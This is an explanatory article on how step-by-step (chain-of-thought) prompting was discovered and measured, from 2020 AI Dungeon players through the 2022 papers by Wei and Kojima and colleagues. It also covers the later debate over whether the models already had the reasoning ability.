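# Step-by-step prompting and the discovery of reasoning ability in released language models

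## Language models, prompts and tests of reasoning

In step-by-step prompting, the user words a prompt so that a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. Two groups got far more correct answers this way on problems that take several steps, without changing the models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples into the prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Players of a text game had come across the same effect in 2020, weeks after the language model GPT-3 appeared.

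The result seemed to conflict with earlier work, in which researchers had tested large language models at length and reported that they were poor at reasoning. Either those tests had missed an ability the models already had, or a few words in the prompt had supplied it, and people still disagree about which. It helps to know how a language model produces text and how researchers test it to follow the argument.

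### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical settings) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

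In symbols, the model splits the probability of a whole text into a product,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

One run of the network is called a forward pass. The network takes in the text so far, passes it through a fixed stack of layers (96 in GPT-3) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of twenty tokens takes twenty forward passes.

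A language model uses the same number of layers however hard the question is. If it answers a word problem immediately, it makes one pass through those layers, or a few if the answer is several tokens long. If it writes out its working first, it makes a pass for every token of the working, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Later steps can then build on earlier subtotals, whether correct or wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) warned in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that a solution that goes off course soon becomes impossible to correct.

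How a model responds to a question also depends on any further training. A base model has had only the training just described, so it continues text and may well write another question after answering the first. Kojima and colleagues had to set a stop signal to prevent this in every model they ran outside OpenAI's instruction-tuned series. An instruction-tuned model has had extra training on requests and good responses, often with people rating its answers. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), training on human feedback helps particularly with prompts that contain no examples.

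Developers train a reasoning model further, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) on problems whose answers a program can check, until it writes long chains of thought without being asked. The 2022 experiments used no such models. But the difference between base and instruction-tuned models did matter, because the best-known results from Kojima and colleagues come from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 whose training data OpenAI had only partly described.

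### Prompts, exemplars and decoding

The prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. Before GPT-3, the normal way to get a language model to do a particular job was fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put examples in the prompt, without changing the parameters. They illustrated this with a translation task, reprinted in the survey *The Prompt Report* (2024). A zero-shot prompt has only the instruction "Translate English to French" and the word "cheese". A few-shot prompt adds solved cases, called exemplars, between the two, such as "sea otter" with "loutre de mer" beside it. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 exemplars, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once.

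A model that translates "cheese" after seeing three exemplars might have learned from them, or it might have recognised a pattern from its training. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave both possibilities open. Much of the later argument about step-by-step prompting is about a version of the same question.

In what Wei and colleagues call standard prompting, an example for a school arithmetic problem consists of the question and its answer, without any working. One example is the question of how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, followed by "The answer is 11." The model then gets a new question and follows the pattern by answering straight away.

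The software still has to pick each token from the list of probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The software divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and a temperature of zero means greedy decoding. Cobbe and colleagues used a temperature of zero when the model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred. With a hundred guesses, they counted how many problems at least one guess got right, a measure now usually called pass@k. Wei and colleagues and Kojima and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, so their scores generally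 reflect a single attempt at each problem.

### The main tests

Cobbe and colleagues had people write the 8,500 word problems in GSM8K, short for Grade School Math. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the researchers judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, so each person eats 6. When other workers re-solved the problems, they still disagreed on 1.7% of them, so small differences between scores near 100% mean little.

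MultiArith, which Subhro Roy and Dan Roth published in 2015, is older and easier. Kojima and colleagues used 600 problems from it. In a typical problem, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box, and the solver has to find the total number of pieces, which is 28.

The competition problems are much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 of them from American school contests, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. One of the easier problems gives Tom a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles and asks how many different groups of two he can choose. Two yellows make one group and two different colours make six, so the answer is 7. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 problems to each of a handful of university students. One who disliked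 mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from that collection. It comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues tested their models on it and described it as representative of the MATH test problems. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for instance in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*.

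Hendrycks and colleagues drew some of their problems from AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and put them at the hardest of their five levels. Each exam has fifteen questions with whole-number answers. The first question on a 2025 exam, an easy one by the contest's standards, is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b those numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Nine times the first exceeds the second by 56, so b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves b = 21 and b = 49 and a sum of 70. With only fifteen questions, one more right answer raises the score by almost 7 percentage points, so small differences between models on a single AIME exam deserve little weight.

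A program can mark all of these tests by comparing only the final answer with the correct one, so a right answer gets full marks even if the working is wrong.

### What researchers believed in 2021

What follows is history, and the experiments of 2022 and after overturned a good deal of it.

By 2021 researchers had generally found that larger language models did better at nearly everything. The best evidence of exceptions came from DeepMind, where Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, trained six models on the same data, ranging from 44 million parameters to 280 billion for Gopher. They compared Gopher with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher did better by more than a quarter on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16. Accuracy at spotting figures of speech rose from 16.8% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 52.7% for Gopher. Gains were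 much smaller in mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense, though for common sense this was partly because the small models were already fairly good. On high-school mathematics Gopher did worse than a smaller model. Rae and colleagues concluded that for some kinds of mathematical and logical task it was "unlikely that *scale* alone will lead to performance breakthroughs".

GPT-3 had shown something similar in arithmetic a year earlier. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. On problems with three single digits and two operations, such as 9 × (7 + 5), it got only 21.3% right. Most people would find such a problem easier than adding two three-digit numbers, but it takes two steps, and the second uses the result of the first.

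Some researchers worked out how large a model would have to be if the trends held. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the models they tested on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, and estimated that reaching 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, more than 10²³ times as many as GPT-3 has. They called mathematical problem solving "beyond the capabilities of computers" and asked for new algorithms. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that an 80% score on GSM8K would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, even after training on the full set of worked solutions. They rightly described the extrapolation as naive. By 2023, Lightman and colleagues had reported 78% on their sample of MATH problems, with the help of a second model trained on human judgements of each step.

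The usual remedy in 2021 was fine-tuning on worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on the GSM8K solutions, and added a calculator because the models so often slipped on plain arithmetic. They then built a second model, a verifier, to check the first. The procedure went like this:

1. Fine-tune a model on the worked solutions, but only briefly, so that its answers stay varied.
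2. Have it write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is right.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions and hand in the one the verifier rates highest.

According to figures listed by Kojima and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 scored 33% on GSM8K after fine-tuning and 55% with a verifier. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one, so adding a verifier helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in size. However, the verifier's training labels marked a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by luck. Results also began to fall beyond about 400 samples per problem, probably because a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores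 highly.

Training a model on worked solutions was also expensive. In their survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Huang and Chang (2022) point out that someone has to write all the solutions, and that the resulting model has trained for one kind of problem and may be relying on quirks of the data.

In a side experiment in the same work, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer without steps, and its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. So there was already good evidence in 2021 that writing out the steps mattered, at least for a model trained to do it. But Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier tested models on much harder problems and found that they were less accurate when they wrote a full solution before answering. They took this to mean that models could not yet use their own working.

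### From a low score to "the model cannot"

It was therefore natural to attribute a low score to the model rather than the test. Comparing models requires giving them all the same test, and the work on GPT-3 had set the format, which was a few examples with answers but no working, followed by the question. Few-shot prompts also seemed generous. Brown and colleagues had conceded that a zero-shot test can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer the tester wants, but a few-shot prompt included solved examples that showed the form. And because scores on so many other tasks rose with model size under the same kind of test, the models seemed to be the reason that reasoning scores stayed flat.

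Rae and colleagues concluded from Gopher's results in mathematics and common sense that such models have "limited reasoning capabilities". But apart from the tasks that measured plain text prediction, all their tests were multiple choice. They took the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so the model wrote nothing. A low score could mean that Gopher was unable to reason through the problem, or that it had no room to do so, and there was no way to tell which from the score. The following year, Wei and colleagues wrote that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what large language models can do.

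## How the effect was found and measured, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon gave some outsiders access to a test version of its API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive a continuation. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), Gwern Branwen describes trying it that June. Most people did not have API access, but on 23 July the blog post *GPT-3* (2020) directed readers to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types what their character does or says and a language model writes what happens next. One of the game's models was a version of GPT-3, and players could steer a story towards any subject, including maths.

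### Arithmetic in a text game

When players asked GPT-3 directly to multiply two numbers, it usually got the answer wrong, as Brown and colleagues had found in their tests. According to Branwen's *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), early users discovered in July 2020 that they could get the right answer by setting up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the problem one step at a time. The oldest records in Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* are anonymous threads from 4chan's video game section. In one, players came across the effect while talking to Holo the Wise Wolf, a character from a Japanese novel series. A screenshot from another shows arithmetic in a scenario with Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*.

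A model that answers 83 × 42 at once has to produce 3,486 straight from the question. A character in a dialogue can first say that 80 × 42 is 3,360, then that 3 × 42 is 126, and then add the two. The player can correct a subtotal if it is wrong.

On 17 July 2020 the Twitter user KaryoKleptid posted two experiments of this kind. In one, the user got GPT-3 to find an answer by brute force, trying candidates one after another and checking each.

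Zachary Robertson then published a longer attempt on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Robertson wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means reducing the problem to a smaller copy of itself:

sum(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = x₁ + sum(x₂, …, xₙ).

Robertson first asked GPT-3, in conversation, to name the two steps needed to add up a list of numbers, and prompted it again when it explained the first one badly. Robertson then ran two separate conversations, one in which GPT-3 picked out the first number on the list and one in which it kept the running total. It picked out numbers very well but made mistakes when adding larger ones, and a full run needed two retries. Robertson called the idea unoriginal, but did not know of anyone who had carried it out before.

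In *How far away is this from being implementable?*, another player, oceaninthemiddleofanisland, sorted the tricks into a few strategies. A player could break the problem into smaller steps, allow several drafts, have GPT-3 write a plan first, or have it simulate several people, one of whom criticised the others. Together these greatly improved results on tasks where one wrong digit makes the answer wrong, such as 83 × 42. But GPT-3 still could not keep a rhyme going, even when the player tried several drafts, reminders of the word to rhyme with, and phonetic spelling.

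These reports are good evidence that the effect existed in 2020, but they don't show how large or reliable it was. Nobody counted successes over a fixed set of problems, and people were more likely to post successes than failures. The player often chose the steps, corrected mistakes or asked for another try, so some of the reasoning in a successful transcript was the player's own. The player's and GPT-3's contributions could also be hard to separate. In one exchange in the LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 Capable of Reasoning*, the player was putting questions to a character named Hawking, who got one about plates wrong. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line as well, which corrected Hawking and gave the right answer.

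Failures were just as hard to interpret. The game's default setting mixed GPT-3 with the older, much smaller GPT-2, which was partly why the blogger who recommended AI Dungeon in July was unimpressed at first. Even players who had paid for the GPT-3 version, "Dragon", sometimes got the weaker "Griffin" model without noticing, as oceaninthemiddleofanisland found. Some readers who tried to copy Robertson's results got much worse ones. The wording of a prompt could also matter a great deal. Arram Sabeti argued that month, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality* (2020), that if GPT-3 fails at a task, this shows only that the prompt didn't work.

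### A sentence in place of the player

One obvious improvement was to remove the need for a player. In 2020 a user of the forum Hacker News reported that it helped to have GPT-3 add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses. In February 2021, *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) developed the idea much further. Reynolds and McDonell credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid with showing that GPT-3 did better at mathematics when a dialogue broke the problem into steps, and remarked that people had mostly shared such techniques on blogs and social media. A method that needs a person at every step is no use for testing a model on thousands of questions, but they proposed that for many tasks a short general phrase would be enough to start the model on a step-by-step procedure.

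One of Reynolds and McDonell's phrases was "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They placed it after the question and let GPT-3 continue at a temperature of zero. In their mathematical example, f(x) = x*x and the task is to find f(f(3)). The right answer is 81, because f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. The phrase got GPT-3 to write out steps, but they led to the wrong answer. GPT-3 replaced f(f(3)) with f(3*3), turned that into 3*3*3 and arrived at 27. It then correctly worked out that f(3) = 9 but still concluded that f(f(3)) = 27. Reynolds and McDonell printed this solution without mentioning the mistake.

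They used the same phrase on a multiple-choice question from the SAT, an American college entrance test, which asks for a pair of words related in the same way as "braggart" and "modesty". GPT-3 wrote a sensible four-step plan that began by identifying how those two words are related. The printed text ends after the plan, before GPT-3 chooses an answer. In another version, a template made the model discuss the options one by one.

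Letting a model write freely also creates a practical problem, since a program has to find the answer somewhere in the text. The model may never state one, or may drift off the subject. Reynolds and McDonell dealt with this by adding the words "Thus, the correct answer is" themselves and letting the model complete the sentence. To decide when, they had GPT-3 calculate, after each new token, how probable those words were as the next part of the text:

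P("Thus, the correct answer is" | question and reasoning so far).

They inserted the words when this probability peaked, which they took as a sign that the reasoning was complete. They also warned against letting the model give a verdict too early, because everything it writes afterwards may only justify that verdict.

By early 2021, Reynolds and McDonell had published a zero-shot prompt for step-by-step reasoning and tried it on the original GPT-3, but they had not measured its accuracy. They reported accuracy figures only for French-to-English translation. For the step-splitting phrase, they gave a handful of examples and called for large tests. The one arithmetic example was wrong.

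### Training models to show their work

Academic researchers had meanwhile been training models to write out steps. Wei and colleagues trace this work to Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a model from scratch to write out the reasoning for algebra problems in ordinary language along with the answers. Their multiple-choice problems, known as AQuA, later became a standard test for step-by-step prompting. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions, and Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, which introduced the name "scratchpad" for the intermediate working that a language model writes before its answer.

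A scratchpad for addition follows the method children learn at school. To add 134 and 266, the model starts with the rightmost column, where 4 + 6 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 3 + 6 + 1 = 10, so it again writes 0 and carries 1. The last column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so it writes 4. It then reverses the digits to get 400.

In *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, Akyürek and Akyürek (2022) tested which parts of such a scratchpad mattered. They gave three exemplars to Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code, and tested it on 100 pairs of numbers of each length. With numbers in their usual form, the scratchpad gave no benefit over exemplars with bare answers. When they put commas between the digits, the ordinary few-shot prompt failed completely, while the scratchpad prompt did much better, though still not as well as the ordinary prompt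 had done on ordinary numbers. Performance fell sharply when they left out the written digits and carries, and even a label showing which number in a column was the carry made a consistent difference. Written steps were thus very useful for an unfamiliar version of the task but added nothing when the model could already do it directly.

### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues at Google combined the two lines of research in January 2022. They took the use of written solutions from the work on training and the idea of putting examples in the prompt from Brown and colleagues, so they needed only eight written solutions instead of thousands.

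The exemplar about Roger's tennis balls shows how small the change is. The question stays the same, but the answer now includes the reasoning before the final result of 11: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 balls each make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.

The exemplar is followed by a new question: a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more, so how many does it have? After the standard exemplar, the model answers 27. When the exemplar includes steps, the model writes that the cafeteria had 23 apples originally, that 23 − 20 = 3 were left after lunch, and that 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. The exemplar doesn't explain subtraction or mention apples, and it involves a multiplication that the new problem doesn't need.

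Wei and colleagues used the same eight exemplars for four collections of word problems, including GSM8K. For the fifth, they took four exemplars from the AQuA training set because AQuA's questions are multiple choice. They say they did not tune the wording of their eight exemplars to improve results.

The researchers tested the prompts on five families of models. Four were general language models: instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, and Google's LaMDA (up to 137 billion parameters), PaLM (up to 540 billion) and UL2 (20 billion). The fifth was Codex. UL2 came out in May 2022, so some of these results were added after the original work in January.

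The best-known result is PaLM's on GSM8K. The 540-billion-parameter model solved 17.9% of the problems when prompted with eight ordinary examples, and 56.9% when the examples included reasoning steps. The previous best was 55%, which Cobbe and colleagues had reached with a verifier. PaLM led by only two points, but it had no extra training for the task and made only one attempt at each problem.

PaLM's score on GSM8K is also sometimes given as 58.1%. Kojima and colleagues use that figure in their introduction but list 56.9% in their results table, and do not explain the difference. The model working alone scored 56.9%, and the higher figure probably comes from a set-up in which a calculator program redoes the model's arithmetic.

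PaLM also set new records on two of the other collections, SVAMP and MAWPS, and came within 2 percentage points of the record on AQuA and ASDiv. It had already beaten the old SVAMP record with standard prompting, so written steps were not needed to beat it.

The choice of exemplars might have explained the results, since earlier researchers had found that reordering the exemplars alone could move GPT-3's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Wei and colleagues therefore had two other team members independently write out steps for the same questions, and had the first writer produce a terser version. They also drew three random sets of eight exemplars from the GSM8K training problems, whose solutions other people had written for a different purpose. When they tested all of these on the largest LaMDA model, the scores varied, but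 every set beat standard prompting by a wide margin. For LaMDA they also averaged the main results over five random orders of the exemplars, and the order made little difference.

Kojima and colleagues later tested a different model, text-davinci-002. They split the eight exemplars into two groups of four and scored 89.2% on MultiArith with one group and 90.5% with the other. Two exemplars gave 84.8%, and all eight gave 93.0%. However, results got worse when the exemplars were of a different type from the question, for example when they came from another kind of test. A user can be fairly careless about the wording of the steps but still has to choose suitable problems.

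To check whether correct answers came with correct reasoning, Wei and colleagues read a random sample of 50 chains of thought in which the largest LaMDA model had answered a GSM8K problem correctly. The reasoning was correct throughout in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. They also read 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer. Of these, 46% were almost right, apart from a calculation error, a symbol mix-up or one missing step. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or were incoherent.

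A calculation in *NN Inner Monologue* helps explain why near misses were so common. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A model that is 90% reliable at each step solves a five-step problem only 59% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable solves it 95% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but one wrong step often ruins an otherwise correct solution.

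The samples were small, the people who read them had invented the method, and LaMDA was a much weaker model than PaLM. Even so, 48 correct chains out of 50 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the steps were mostly decoration. It doesn't prove that the model used the steps to get the answer, since it could have written correct steps and still have reached the same answer without them.

### "Let's think step by step"

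Wei and colleagues took it for granted that a hard task needed exemplars, and did not report how the models did without any. In May 2022 Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, removed the exemplars and kept only a phrase. This is zero-shot chain of thought. They used one fixed sentence on twelve sets of problems, ranging from arithmetic to working out dates, and ran the model twice on each problem:

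1. They put the question after the letter Q and started the answer for the model with "Let's think step by step." The model continued from there and wrote out its reasoning.
2. They took the whole of that text, reasoning included, and added a phrase to draw out the answer. For arithmetic this was "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completed the sentence.

If x′ is the question with the phrase added, z the reasoning and a the closing phrase, then

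z = M(x′) and ŷ = M(x′ + z + a),

where M stands for running the model until it stops, a plus sign joins pieces of text, and ŷ is the text that contains the final answer. For the problem about Adam's candy, the first run might produce the statement that 2 + 5 = 7 boxes of 4 pieces make 28 pieces, and the second would then produce 28. The second run solves the problem that Reynolds and McDonell had tackled by watching the probability of a closing phrase. Kojima and colleagues simply waited for the model to finish.

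A program then took the first number in the completed answer and ignored the rest. If the model wrote "probably 375 and 376", the program graded 375.

The table gives their percentages of correct answers for text-davinci-002 and the largest PaLM model. The PaLM figures with exemplars come from Wei and colleagues.

| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM, MultiArith | PaLM, GSM8K |
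|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 | 25.5 | 12.5 |
| Eight exemplars with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 | – | 17.9 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 | 66.1 | 43.0 |
| Eight exemplars with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 | – | 56.9 |

Adding eight solved problems without working to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by about 5 percentage points, while adding a single sentence and no solved problems raised it by 30. Solved problems that showed the working did better still, though on GSM8K the sentence alone gave most of that gain. Combining the sentence with those worked problems raised the GSM8K score from 48.7% to 51.5% and left the MultiArith score almost unchanged.

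The low scores for direct answers are a little misleading, because they depend on how the tester asks for the answer. Kojima and colleagues repeated the experiment with the plainer closing phrase "The answer is". Direct scores rose from 17.7% to 22.7% on MultiArith and from 10.4% to 12.5% on GSM8K, which hardly affects the conclusion. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, the direct score rose from 12.8% to 53.8%. There are only two possible answers, so a score of 12.8% probably means that the model often failed to give either. Step-by-step prompting seems to add 79 percentage points on this task with the first closing phrase, but it adds 34 with the second. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, an apparent gain of 42 points disappears with the second phrase. The arithmetic results are therefore much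 safer evidence than the largest gains on other tasks.

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith. Shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered the score from 78.7% to 57.5%. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than using no phrase. They ran seven of the 16 in August 2022, after the rest of their GPT-3 experiments in April and May. The comparison shows that adding just any text to the prompt did not improve GPT-3's accuracy, and that a user could easily pick a phrase that scored well below the best one.

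"Let's think step by step" did not help on every task. In June 2022 Akyürek and Akyürek tried two versions of it on their addition task, without exemplars, and neither helped. Their detailed scratchpad did help on numbers with commas between the digits. "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify the steps, and the ones the model generated for digit-by-digit addition were apparently not useful.

### Many chains and a vote

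With greedy decoding, the model writes a single chain of thought for each problem. In March 2022 Wang and colleagues, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. If m chains end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

â = the answer a for which the number of chains with aᵢ = a is largest.

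Suppose a model writes five chains for the cafeteria problem. Three end in 9, one in 27 because the model skipped a step, and one in 29 because it forgot to subtract the 20. The vote gives 9. Voting works because wrong chains usually reach different answers, while correct chains reach the same answer even if they take different routes. It fails when the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

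On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's score with exemplars from 56.9% to 74.4%. Kojima and colleagues report a larger increase for zero-shot chain of thought, from 43.0% to 70.1%, and an increase from 66.1% to 89.0% on MultiArith. Voting therefore shrank the advantage of hand-written exemplars over one fixed sentence on GSM8K from about 14 percentage points to about 4. Many of the single-attempt failures must have been on problems that the model solved in a good share of its attempts.

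A vote is a stricter measure than pass@k. It also yields a usable answer, because votes can be counted without knowing the solution or training a verifier. Voting requires more computing, since ten chains take about ten times as long to generate as one.

With eight worked examples in its prompt and a majority vote over its sampled answers, PaLM came within 6 points of 80%. Cobbe and colleagues had expected that reaching 80% would take a model about 18,500 times as large.

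### Which models the scores describe

The players of 2020 and the researchers of 2022 used different versions of GPT-3, though they are often said to have found the same thing in it. Players had a version adapted to AI Dungeon. Reynolds and McDonell used the original large model, davinci. Kojima and colleagues got their best-known figures from text-davinci-002, whose instruction tuning used data up to June 2021. That training could have included requests for explanations or worked solutions. The improvement from 17.7% to 78.7% therefore shows what a prompt could achieve with a model on sale in 2022, but not that the same ability was present in June 2020.

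PaLM was a base model, and the sentence raised its GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, about as much as it did for text-davinci-002, so the effect doesn't require instruction tuning. But PaLM was three times the size of GPT-3 and two years newer, so its result doesn't show how much of the ability the 2020 model had. Transcripts from AI Dungeon show that, with a person's help, the 2020 model could sometimes solve a sum in steps after failing to solve it directly. Given the sentence from Reynolds and McDonell, it also wrote steps without that help, though they weren't always correct.

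### Who was first

In April 2026 the journalist Alex Reisner retold the story in *The Atlantic* under the headline "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". The summary on his website says that AI companies are "just copying a trick" that the gamers invented. Branwen makes the more restrained claim that several groups rediscovered the trick, including academics who called it "scratchpad" and "chain of thought".

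The dates support the players' claim to have been first with GPT-3. KaryoKleptid's posts are from July 2020, a year and a half before Wei and colleagues' work, and Branwen's directory places the 4chan threads before those posts. Reynolds and McDonell also published a sentence very similar to "Let's think step by step" fifteen months before Kojima and colleagues.

It is much less clear whether the later researchers copied the AI Dungeon players. Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell, who had credited the players by name, but only for the point that results vary with the exemplars. They describe their method as combining few-shot prompting with earlier research on training models to write solutions. Ling and colleagues began that research in 2017, three years before AI Dungeon had GPT-3, so Wei and colleagues could have developed their eight exemplars from it without knowing about the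 game. Kojima and colleagues also cite Reynolds and McDonell, as an example of people designing prompts by hand.

The groups' findings also differed somewhat. The players showed that a person could talk GPT-3 through a sum. Reynolds and McDonell replaced that person's guidance with a sentence. Wei and colleagues were the first to show, on standard tests and with several models, that a few worked examples could more than triple a score. Kojima and colleagues showed that one sentence could do nearly as well. Before 2022, skeptics could fairly point to hand-picked transcripts and a worked example that ended in 27.

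## The view that the ability was already in the model

The measurements of 2022 made it hard to dispute that a prompt could multiply a model's score, but people still disagreed about why. On the location view, the model had already acquired the ability in training, and the prompt only got the model to use it. Reynolds and McDonell argued for this view in February 2021, first for exemplars in general and then for reasoning.

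### Examples as directions

Reynolds and McDonell thought that GPT-3 often doesn't learn a task from the examples in the prompt, although Brown and colleagues' description of language models as "few-shot learners" suggests that it does. They wrote that the main function of the examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks".

A prompt has to specify the task clearly because most prompts have many reasonable continuations. When GPT-3 is given "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, its most common failure, according to Reynolds and McDonell, is to write another French sentence. Putting the French in quotation marks makes a translation more likely, and including a list of French sentences with their English translations makes almost any other continuation unlikely. Ten such pairs are enough to make the task clear but far too few to teach French.

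If that is right, a prompt that makes the task clear without examples should do about as well. Reynolds and McDonell tested this on French-to-English translation with two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie. They scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one written by a person. One prompt put the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. Another included the words "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase".

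| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Plain labels, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Plain labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Plain labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The translator prompt beat OpenAI's format with ten examples on both models, while the plain labels beat it only on Curie. Adding ten examples to the plain labels raised the scores by less than a point. Adding a single example lowered them by more than 5 points, apparently because GPT-3 treated the example as the start of a story and carried its content into the translation. This drop is easier to explain if examples show the model what kind of text it is continuing than if they teach it to translate.

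However, OpenAI's scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, are higher than any in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not fit 64 examples into a prompt through the API, and they may have compared their results with those of larger models. They assumed that Babbage and Curie had 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but Kojima and colleagues list them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. If the smaller figures are right, Curie's best score of 33.4 should be compared with OpenAI's 36.4, and a long list of examples may still have added a few points.

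Translation is also the easiest case for the location view. Brown and colleagues had already written that GPT-3 must have learned to translate in training. They thought GPT-3 was more likely to learn from the prompt on artificial tasks, such as unscrambling words or using made-up words. To extend the argument to arithmetic, Reynolds and McDonell also had to claim that GPT-3 had already learned many general procedures for working through a problem. On this view, a prompt only has to signal that the model should use one of them. They reported that the opening "For a problem like this," was often enough.

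An experiment by Kojima and colleagues supports this more directly. On the AQuA algebra problems, text-davinci-002 scored 22.4% when it answered directly. It scored 31.9% when the prompt included examples of step-by-step answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions, close to the 33.5% it reached with "Let's think step by step". Those examples contain no algebra, so they probably helped by showing the model to reason first and then pick a letter. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the model scored only 27.0% with the same examples, compared with 78.7% with "Let's think step by step".

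Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, express a similar idea in terms of information. A model could correctly answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer the questioner wants. Picking one of m equally likely ways to respond takes log₂ m bits, no matter how much the model had to learn before it could respond in any of those ways. The paper is about fine-tuning examples, but the same reasoning applies to exemplars in a prompt.

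### What a failed test shows

In 2020, after trying out prompts on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. If one prompt works, the model can do the task, but if it fails, another might still work.

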